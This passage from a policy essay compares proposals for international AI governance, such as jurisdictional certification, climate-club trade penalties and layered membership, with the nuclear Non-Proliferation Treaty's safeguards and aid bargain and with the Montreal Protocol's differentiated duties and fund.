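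The evidence is mixed for the remaining premise, that excluded states have little reason to comply. Exporters already follow foreign rules that their governments had no part in writing, because they want to sell abroad. But that incentive does not give a government trained investigators or a reason to use them, and a government may be less willing to close a profitable data centre or share police evidence for a group that shut it out.

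### How a regulatory haven forms

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity because its rules are weaker. Suppose safety rules cost a developer $40 million a year at home, including tests, outside auditors and delayed releases, and would cost it $10 million a year in a second country. Moving would save $30 million a year, or $120 million over four years. If moving its engineers and building a new site cost $200 million, the company would stay.

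The company may not have to move its engineers, though. If the home country's law covers only training on its own territory, the company can rent a data centre abroad. If this costs an extra $20 million over the four years, the company is still $100 million better off training abroad. The home country loses its oversight even though the company's offices stay where they are. A law that covered the company's training anywhere in the world would prevent this, but the company could still move its whole business abroad, at greater expense.

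The host government can also gain. Imagine that the data centre brings it $15 million a year in tax, while weak rules add $500 million a year to the expected harm worldwide. If the host suffers one per cent of that harm, it loses $5 million and has a net gain of $10 million. The other countries lose $495 million. A neighbour that wants the same data centre then has a reason to offer even weaker rules.

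These figures are invented, but companies do move computing across borders to get around restrictions. On 16 November 2026 the US government tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Experts said the change closed a loophole involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The case is good evidence that computing can move. It is only weak evidence that safety rules would make it move, because a ban on buying chips is a much stronger reason to go abroad than the cost of a safety test.

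The new rule also shows what a country can lose when a few powers control access to chips. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Brazilian company that wants to build a data centre in São Paulo with these chips needs Washington's permission, while an American competitor there does not. The rule applies to Singapore even though the country had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States one day earlier.

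### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and his co-authors proposed jurisdictional certification as a way to start with few countries and still deal with havens. It covers civilian AI only and would work as follows:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law. Its own regulator, not the international body, deals with the companies.
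3. The organisation examines whether the country's rules meet the standards and whether the government enforces them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
5. In the strictest version, after a period of notice, a country must have these trade bans in its own law to be certified at all.

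The last step is meant to solve a familiar problem with sanctions, which is that governments often promise to punish an offender and then find reasons to keep trading with it. Under the strict version, a member that kept trading would endanger its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. The division of labour in the second step addresses secrecy. International staff would judge a regulator's work without needing to enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, which should make the scheme easier for the leading states to accept.

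Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime, and that the threat of losing trade would draw in others. Aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering already have international bodies that set standards for national authorities in this way.

The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer inspecting a container of shirts cannot tell whether the factory used a model from an uncertified country to plan its production. Open-weight models make detection harder, since a firm in a certified country can run one developed anywhere. Bans on online AI services or on chips would be easier to enforce. The plan also needs members with large markets. If the United States stayed out, the others would have to refuse American goods that contain AI, and few could afford the lost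 trade.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economic argument for such penalties comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts with the problem of free-riding, which arises because a country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions while most of the benefit goes to others. In the paper's simplest model, a country acting alone with a share θ of world output sets a carbon price of θ × γ, where γ is the worldwide damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25 and the country produces a tenth of world output, its price is $2.50. Given the actual sizes of economies, the average price is about 12 per cent of the efficient one.

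Small voluntary groups do only slightly better. Two countries gain by taking each other's damage into account, but each additional member raises the price that all members must charge for emissions, which makes leaving more tempting. Ten identical countries would settle into five pairs, with an average price one fifth of the efficient level. This is a reason to doubt that a small AI agreement would grow by itself. It is weaker evidence about how much such an agreement could achieve at the start, because two of ten equal countries produce a fifth of the emissions, whereas the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers.

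Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. He tested it in a model of 15 regions, using every combination of four carbon prices ($12.50 to $100 a tonne) and 11 tariff rates (zero to 10 per cent). In 38 of the 44 combinations, he found a stable membership, meaning one that no group of regions could gain by changing.

Without a tariff, no region joined. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of about 2 or 3 per cent was enough for full participation. At $50, it took a tariff of at least 5 per cent to come close to the full benefit, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in. A higher carbon price steeply raises the cost of membership but does not raise the penalty for staying out.

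An example for the United States shows how strongly a tariff can change the calculation. It assumes that the carbon price is $25 and that all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are annual net benefits in 2011 dollars.

| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
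| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Nordhaus's climate club model applies to AI only in part. He found that duties based on the carbon in each product did little to attract members, because many emissions come from producing things that are not traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than one per cent of its electricity. An import ban limited to goods that contain AI is more like those duties than like his uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, although a ban is harsher than a duty.

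The other difference is that a single AI developer outside the agreement might cause much of the harm that the members wanted to prevent. A country outside the climate club only adds its own emissions to a total, so a club with 90 per cent of emitters still achieves most of its goal. Nordhaus did not model catastrophic thresholds and noted that they raise separate problems for stability.

### Would the penalties fall hardest on poor countries?

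Critics of trade penalties can find support in Nordhaus's own example. The United States gains $36.7 billion a year in trade benefits from joining, because it collects tariffs from the countries still outside. Those countries are poorer, since every high-income country is a member. Small economies also have little power to retaliate, and some depend on a few export markets. Under the certification plan, a country could fail just because it has no AI regulator, even if nobody there trains a dangerous model.

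Nordhaus would reply that an effective penalty is seldom used. If every country joins, nobody pays it, and in his simulations every region preferred a club with modest carbon prices to no club, because each suffers less climate damage. Poverty alone did not determine who joined. Sub-Saharan Africa took part in 70 per cent of the cases with a tariff, as often as the United States, while India took part in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa did badly mainly because its economy uses so much carbon.

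This reply is weaker for AI. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, though their figures vary widely. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what an AI safety agreement would save Zambia, so its government would have to weigh a visible penalty against a benefit it has to take on trust.

The model also rules out retaliation by outsiders, which is unrealistic for a large power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the November chip rule. Nordhaus himself presented the club as an extended example, questioned whether it is just to treat all countries alike, and warned of the danger to world trade.

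Nordhaus suggests exempting poor countries until they reach the middle-income group, when they would take on full duties. For AI, an exemption based on income could create the haven that the agreement was meant to prevent, since a foreign company can build a large data centre in a low-income country. It would be safer to base the exemption on activity. A country with no large data centres and no frontier developer would be certified almost automatically, whatever its income, and would take on more duties only once it had one or the other.

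Another possibility is to help states comply. Trager and colleagues propose that the international body monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff, and that it or a sister organisation share safe AI technology. This needs funding, and Nordhaus warns that bargaining over money can break up a coalition. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer, and the bargaining continues without end. A fixed formula for contributions, agreed at the start, would leave less to renegotiate. The ozone treaty combined trade restrictions on outsiders with payments to poorer members, so the two can coexist in practice.

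### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Certification would need the United States or China, preferably both, but neither has offered to join any such scheme. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his term for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. His position rules out a universal regulator but does not clearly rule out a bargain with Beijing or a small group of allies, and his government has pursued both.

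Xi wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi also asked the wider meeting to keep technology development open. A year earlier, he told the same forum that a world AI organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

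Each position suits the government that holds it. The United States leads in frontier AI and has less to gain from a forum where others can outvote it. China gains partners and customers from a broad organisation that requires little of its developers. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University and a co-author of the certification plan, gave ABC News a similar explanation after the September summit in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

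Some of the countries in between want more global governance. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of it poses an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks.

### Layered membership

Layered membership is a compromise in which all countries may join one agreement, but their duties depend on what they host. States with frontier developers would form the inner layer and accept duties on testing and release. States with large data centres would form a second layer and keep track of who is training what on their territory. Other members would take on lighter duties, such as naming a contact point for warnings and cooperating against misuse.

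This arrangement lets a few states negotiate the hardest rules without excluding the others. It also deals with havens if a country changes layer automatically when it passes a threshold, such as opening a data centre above a certain size. Kazakhstan would know in advance what obligations its planned data centre site would bring. The threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

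The certification plan already contains parts of this design. Trager and colleagues want a board with members from both frontier and non-frontier states, and a core group that negotiates with input from all UN members. They also suggest that a smaller group start in parallel, which might speed up the wider talks because governments that delayed would know the others could go ahead without them.

Countries in the outer layer could reasonably fear that the inner layer will write the rules and present them as finished. Helping to set technical standards is one way they could have influence before that happens. The International Telecommunication Union adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and in July 2026 its Geneva summit hosted the launch of an initiative to build a testing system on that standard. But joining an open forum does not by itself give a country equal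 influence. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work, and a country without engineers to send would be voting on a test that others had designed.

The more serious problem is that the inner layer does not exist, because the United States and China have not agreed to require testing of models before release. Other countries could set up contact points and share warnings without waiting for them, which would help against misuse but do little about a dangerous model still inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

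## What did the nuclear bargain give countries that gave up the weapon?

Layered membership has a precedent in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate to disarm. All other members renounce the weapons and accept inspections in return for a right to share in civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

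Most of the countries that renounced the weapon never had one, with rare exceptions such as South Africa, which dismantled six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. What these countries gained most clearly was neighbours who had made the same promise and accepted inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because cost and the protection of nuclear-armed allies also discouraged governments from building a bomb. The bargain also brought a small amount of aid, but its promise of disarmament has been the least fulfilled.

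### The exchange, article by article

The treaty counts a member as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text on the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. This covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Any amendment needs the approval of all five, so any of them can block a change that would admit another country to the group.

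Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, the rest promise not to receive or make them. Article III requires only the countries without weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It also forbids all parties to export such material, or equipment for making it, unless the material will be under safeguards. The drafters foresaw that safeguards could conflict with development, so the same article requires them to be designed "to avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

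The main benefit is in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a country respects Articles I and II. Parties must also facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help others must do so, taking the needs of developing areas into account, but the treaty does not specify any sum of money.

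Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. This duty is much less precise than the one on countries without weapons, which must have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months of starting to negotiate one. The article's only mention of timing is "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race and not to disarmament, and no inspector checks whether the talks take place.

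Article V also promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Governments lost interest once the fallout and cost became clear, so the promise produced no benefit. If an AI agreement promised a particular technology, that promise could also become worthless within a few years.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

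The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in Vienna in 1957, before the NPT. Its statute, quoted in the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Agency's technical cooperation activities* (2024), instructs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The NPT later gave it the much larger task of inspecting whole countries.

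Safeguards begin with a declaration. The government tells the IAEA what kinds of nuclear material the country has, how much of each and where it is, and provides the design of each plant so that inspectors know where material could leave the plant.

Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Inspectors look for the difference between the books and the physical stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

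If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 120 and ships 90, it should have 530. If the staff find only 529, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, residue in the pipes or an inaccurate scale. To judge such gaps, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A large plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year could have a measurement error of one per cent, or 80 kilograms. That is ten significant quantities, so accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion there.

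Inspectors therefore visit to count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left behind. How often they come depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows a year for natural uranium.

These safeguards work only for material and places that the government has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it accepted routine inspections. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a country also reports on uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit further locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site.

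With both agreements in force, the IAEA can eventually reach a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It did so for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. In Iran, inspectors could not verify highly enriched uranium that the government had previously declared. Three treaty parties had no safeguards agreement in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's summary of that year's results, *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

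Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of these procedures. This is close to the idea of exempting a country from AI duties until it hosts a large data centre or a frontier developer. Under the original version, a government did not have to submit an opening inventory or admit routine inspectors, so the IAEA could not check whether the country still qualified. The IAEA's board revised the text in 2005, but 15 states still had the old version in 2024, and the agency could draw no conclusions about them. Saudi Arabia kept the old version until 2024, even while it built its first research reactor. An AI exemption would need at least a short annual declaration and a duty to report construction plans.

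### What the aid pays for

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and expert advice. The IAEA reported that in 2024 the programme supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, with €135.4 million in total resources. That is an average of about €900,000 each, less than many hospitals pay for one modern radiotherapy machine. Governments propose the projects themselves. For the 2028–2029 cycle, they were asked to submit outlines by the end of May 2026 and advised to use their previous allocation as a budget guide, according to the call circulated by the Turkish nuclear agency TENMAK.

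Cancer care is the best-known example. Many low-income countries have few or no radiotherapy machines, and a machine is of little use without physicists who can calculate the dose. Under the Rays of Hope programme, which began in 2022, the IAEA has helped build hospitals, buy machines and train physicists across 40 countries, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025). The G-77 and China (2026) told the IAEA's board in June that 18 regional "anchor centres" support the work, 11 of them in developing countries. Training physicists builds capacity because they can go on treating patients after a project ends. But the number of countries reached does not show how many patients received treatment.

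Safety spending also counts as aid. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) lists health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security as the largest areas of spending in 2025. A country that learns to handle radioactive sources safely can open a cancer clinic sooner, so both donors and recipients have reasons to support such a project.

Technical cooperation is a poor reward for renouncing the weapon because the IAEA gives it to its members whether or not they have joined the NPT. Pakistan receives it despite having built a bomb outside the treaty.

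### Who pays for each half

All IAEA members must pay a share of the regular budget, whose largest item is verification. These assessed contributions brought in €423.3 million in 2024, according to the IAEA's accounts. Most of the technical cooperation programme depends on a separate fund. Governments agree on a target for that fund and a suggested share for each country, but payment is voluntary.

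The target for the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund in 2024 was €96 million. According to IAEA figures, 111 of the 177 member states paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Payments still reached 95 per cent of the target, so the states that paid nothing must mostly have owed small shares. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) gives a target of €98 million for 2025, and governments had paid 99.6 per cent of it by the end of that year.

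This is a better record than one might expect from voluntary payments. Developing countries complain mainly about the size of the fund and the money outside it. The G-77 and China noted that total new resources for the programme fell in 2025 although more countries were receiving help, and that the programme relied increasingly on extra donations. Donors can attach such money to projects they like and stop giving at any time. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General also asked for predictable money for the fund in September 2026.

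The group's statement also shows how suspicious recipients are of safety conditions. The group insisted that nuclear security should never be a precondition for aid. It also objected to an "integrated approach" that would build safety, security and safeguards into new reactor designs together, and it welcomed the fact that the IAEA's reports no longer use the term. Engineers might find the approach sensible, but a government that wants to import a small reactor may think it gives suppliers another reason to refuse.

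### Supplier controls and the exception for India

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty, but it showed that civilian nuclear aid could help a country develop a bomb.

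The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Members agreed on a list of sensitive goods and on restraint in selling the two technologies that can produce material for weapons: enrichment, which concentrates uranium-235, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. In 1992 they agreed, as a general rule, to supply only countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

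These guidelines are not part of the NPT, and the countries that need the imports had no vote on them. Many developing countries see them as the rules of a cartel that takes back what Article IV promised. Exporters reply that the right to peaceful use depends on keeping the promise not to build weapons. *NPT Article IV*, a US statement reproduced by the New Paradigms Forum, dismissed some complaints about denied technology as "spurious" and blamed a crisis of non-compliance. The treaty's text partly supports both sides, since it mentions neither enrichment nor a duty to sell any particular item.

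In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must have safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on tests. Supporters argued, correctly, that inspectors would see more of the Indian programme than before. But India kept its weapons and gained access to foreign uranium and reactors, the commercial benefit that other countries had received for giving up the option of building weapons. Brazil or South Africa could reasonably conclude that a large market and a strategic friendship with Washington were worth more than compliance.

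The November 2026 rule on AI chips raises a similar problem, because the US government alone decides who needs a licence. If supplier countries want others to accept such controls, they could publish the conditions for access and apply them to friendly countries too.

### Why the review conferences keep failing

Members review the treaty at a conference every five years, where countries without nuclear weapons press for disarmament. Those countries lost leverage in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for political commitments on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty had required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A fixed period would have let countries without nuclear weapons bargain again as its end approached.

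The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm research institute cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reduction came from decisions in Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

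The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), drawing on diplomats' accounts, report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that regional disputes also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such disputes.

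Even with Iran off the agenda, quarrels over North Korea and Ukraine could have stopped the conference, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). A longer-standing grievance concerns the five nuclear-weapon states. Flatoff and Kimball report that these states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations account lists criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START among the deletions. The draft also lost a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, although the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that principle in 2024. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, recounts that disarmament disputes also helped prevent agreement at the fourth conference, in 1990.

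Iran has used Article IV to criticise the IAEA. In a 2026 statement published by Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, its delegate told the agency's technical cooperation committee that taking part in nuclear exchange is a right and that helping others do so is an obligation. He complained that the agency had turned down Iranian experts for some projects, that equipment had not arrived and that applicants could not register for courses. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, according to a later board text (IAEA, 2026). In September 2026 it referred the case to the UN Security Council, according to Financial News' *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time* (2026). Most exporters would find it odd to send nuclear equipment to a country in that position. Yet if political pressure can stop ordinary training, other recipients have reason to worry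 about their own projects.

A failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed to the press after the meeting closed. The risk is that the treaty weakens slowly. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British research group BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked duties as separate. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

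### Does civilian aid help countries build bombs?

India's test suggested that aid could undermine the purpose of the bargain, and political scientists have since looked for a general pattern. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, to compare countries over time, allowing for differences such as wealth and military rivalry. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a bomb look cheaper and more feasible to leaders who later feel threatened.

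Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They found that, since 1972, countries receiving more aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing and processing nuclear fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This finding is narrower than Fuhrmann's and gives no reason to suspect cancer clinics or pest-control projects, which receive most of the programme's money.

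Cause and effect are difficult to separate in both studies. A government that already wants a bomb has a motive to collect civilian agreements, so the ambition may lead to the aid. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so changing a few judgements about when a programme began can also shift a statistical result. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argued that such programmes add technical skill but also make a secret effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

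The studies measure different things, so they can all be partly right. A research agreement may teach useful skills, while a power station that depends on imported fuel gives suppliers leverage. Together, the studies give good reason for caution with enrichment and reprocessing, but little reason to withhold civilian help in general. None of them tests whether aid persuaded countries to stay in the treaty, which was much of the reason for offering it.

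### Fissile material, chips and model weights

Nuclear controls depend on physical facts that only partly apply to AI. Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is hard to make because enrichment and reprocessing need specialised plants, which few countries have. Although twenty-five kilograms of uranium is about the size of a grapefruit and not especially hard to hide, an inspector who watches those plants can account for most of the fissile material that exists.

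Model weights are also very costly to make the first time, but anyone with access can then copy them for almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would cross a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Material accounting can detect stolen uranium because the closing stock falls, but it cannot detect the copying of a file because the original stays where it was.

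Chips are closer to the nuclear case. They are physical objects that a buyer cannot copy, and a handful of companies control the critical steps in making the most advanced ones. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of these chips. A site with 100,000 chips, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company.

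| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest step | Enrichment or reprocessing | Manufacture in a few advanced plants | Training; copying is easy |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, within measurement error | Yes, if makers and owners keep records | The copies, no |
| Sign of theft | Missing stock | Missing chips | Possibly none |
| Useful life | Many human lifetimes | A few years at the frontier | Until better models replace it |
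| Dangerous amount | Fixed by physics | Falls as methods improve | One copy |

The comparison with chips still has limits. Manufacturers ship chips by the million for ordinary business, customers can rent them abroad, and counting them correctly doesn't show what they compute. A threshold for chips also could not stay fixed for decades the way the IAEA's significant quantities have. Controls on chips could therefore help with large training runs if inspectors also had a way to learn what a data centre was doing.

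Civilian and dangerous uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. The IAEA can help a hospital treat cancer without teaching anyone to enrich uranium. A general-purpose AI model that helps a student with chemistry may also help a poisoner, so access policy has to consider what each model can do and who controls it.

The NPT's institutional lessons transfer to AI more easily than its physical controls. An AI agreement could fund assistance and inspection from the same compulsory budget, so that inspection could not grow while assistance depended on donations. It could also give countries with frontier developers obligations with deadlines, and run for a fixed term. A fixed term would let countries without such developers keep the leverage that the NPT's members gave up in 1995, although companies and governments would have less reason to invest in complying with a treaty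 that might expire.

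## How did the ozone and climate treaties set different duties for richer and poorer countries?

Nearly every country contributes to ozone loss and climate change, but in very unequal amounts. The treaties on them therefore use differentiated duties, which vary with a country's capacity, income or role, whereas the nuclear treaty divides its members by whether they had tested a bomb before 1967. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries much the same duties as other countries, with deadlines about ten years later, and a fund soon began to pay their extra costs. The climate treaties first exempted developing countries from targets, and since 2015 each country has set its own. The ozone approach has worked much better, though partly because the problem was easier.

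### Who qualifies for lighter duties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Article 5 of the Protocol gives lighter duties to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of CFCs and halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals. A country had to meet this limit when it joined or at some point before 1999, according to the treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with more weight given to chemicals that destroy more ozone. Americans used more than a kilogram each in 1986, so the test distinguished countries by their use of these chemicals as well as by income.

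The same figure also capped consumption, so a country of 50 million people could consume at most 15,000 tonnes a year. If it averaged 6,000 tonnes a year between 1995 and 1997, its cuts started from 6,000, because the treaty uses whichever figure is lower.

A limit per person still allows populous countries a large total, though. China, with more than a billion people, could have used over 300,000 tonnes a year within the limit, about as much as the United States used in 1986.

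### The same duties, ten years later

Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a qualifying developing country may delay its cuts in ozone-depleting substances by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". The original 1987 text offered this delay, but India and China stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed in London to create a fund for developing countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests that extra time alone was not enough to persuade them, although the treaty's trade limits also gave both countries a reason to join.

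Later agreements extended the method to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't damage it, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits them too.

| Chemicals | Richer countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | End by 1996 | Freeze in 1999, end by 2010 |
| HCFCs | End by 2020, with a small allowance for repairs | Freeze in 2013, cut of 67.5 per cent by 2025, end by 2030 with a small allowance for repairs |
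| HFCs | First cut in 2019, 85 per cent by 2036 | Most: freeze in 2024, cut of 80 per cent by 2045. Later group: freeze in 2028, cut of 85 per cent by 2047 |

The later group for HFCs includes India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, where demand for air conditioning is high or growing fast. The starting point for each country's cuts is its average HFC use over three years plus 65 per cent of its earlier HCFC baseline. This is also lenient, because it leaves room for HFC use to grow as HFCs replace HCFCs.

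Article 5 also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology from richer ones. If a developing country has taken every practicable step and still cannot comply because this help was inadequate, it may notify the Secretariat. The other members must then consider the case at their next meeting, and until they decide, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country over the problem it reported.

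### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund has paid for developing countries' compliance since 1991. Richer members contribute according to the scale that the UN uses to divide its budget. An executive committee of 14 governments, seven richer and seven developing, approves the spending. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set conditions or approve spending without support from the other.

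The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense that a country has only because it obeys the treaty:

grant = conversion cost + extra running costs − savings

A hypothetical refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year. New foam machinery, fire protection and training cost $700,000, and the replacement chemicals add $50,000 during the period that the Fund covers. The new process wastes less material, which saves $100,000, so the grant is $650,000, or $13 for each kilogram of CFCs. That is below the Fund's ceiling of $13.76 a kilogram for household refrigerators, so the project would pass. If the company also wanted to double the factory's output for another $300,000, it would have to pay for the expansion itself. If a company from a rich country owned a fifth of the factory, the Fund would deduct a fifth of the grant.

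The Fund also does not pay to convert factories built after a cut-off date. Without that rule, an investor could build a plant with the old technology just to be paid to replace it. Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that let rich countries buy emission credits from projects in poorer ones. Some Chinese and Indian chemical plants earned so much by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, that they had a reason to make more of the product whose manufacture created it.

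According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion from 1991 to 2025, the committee approved $4.49 billion and the Fund disbursed $3.90 billion. About 8 per cent of the approved money went to countries that use very little of the chemicals. Their projects are often small, such as training customs officers to recognise illegal imports or paying for a national ozone office, but many countries could not have carried out the treaty without such an office.

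### Trade limits and missed targets

Joining also protected a country's trade. Article 4 bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and from importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The original text, printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), let members exempt goods from a non-member country if they found that the country fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. It also exempted equipment that captures or destroys the chemicals from its limits on exporting technology to non-members. An AI agreement could copy the equipment exemption to keep safety tools available even to countries that refuse to join.

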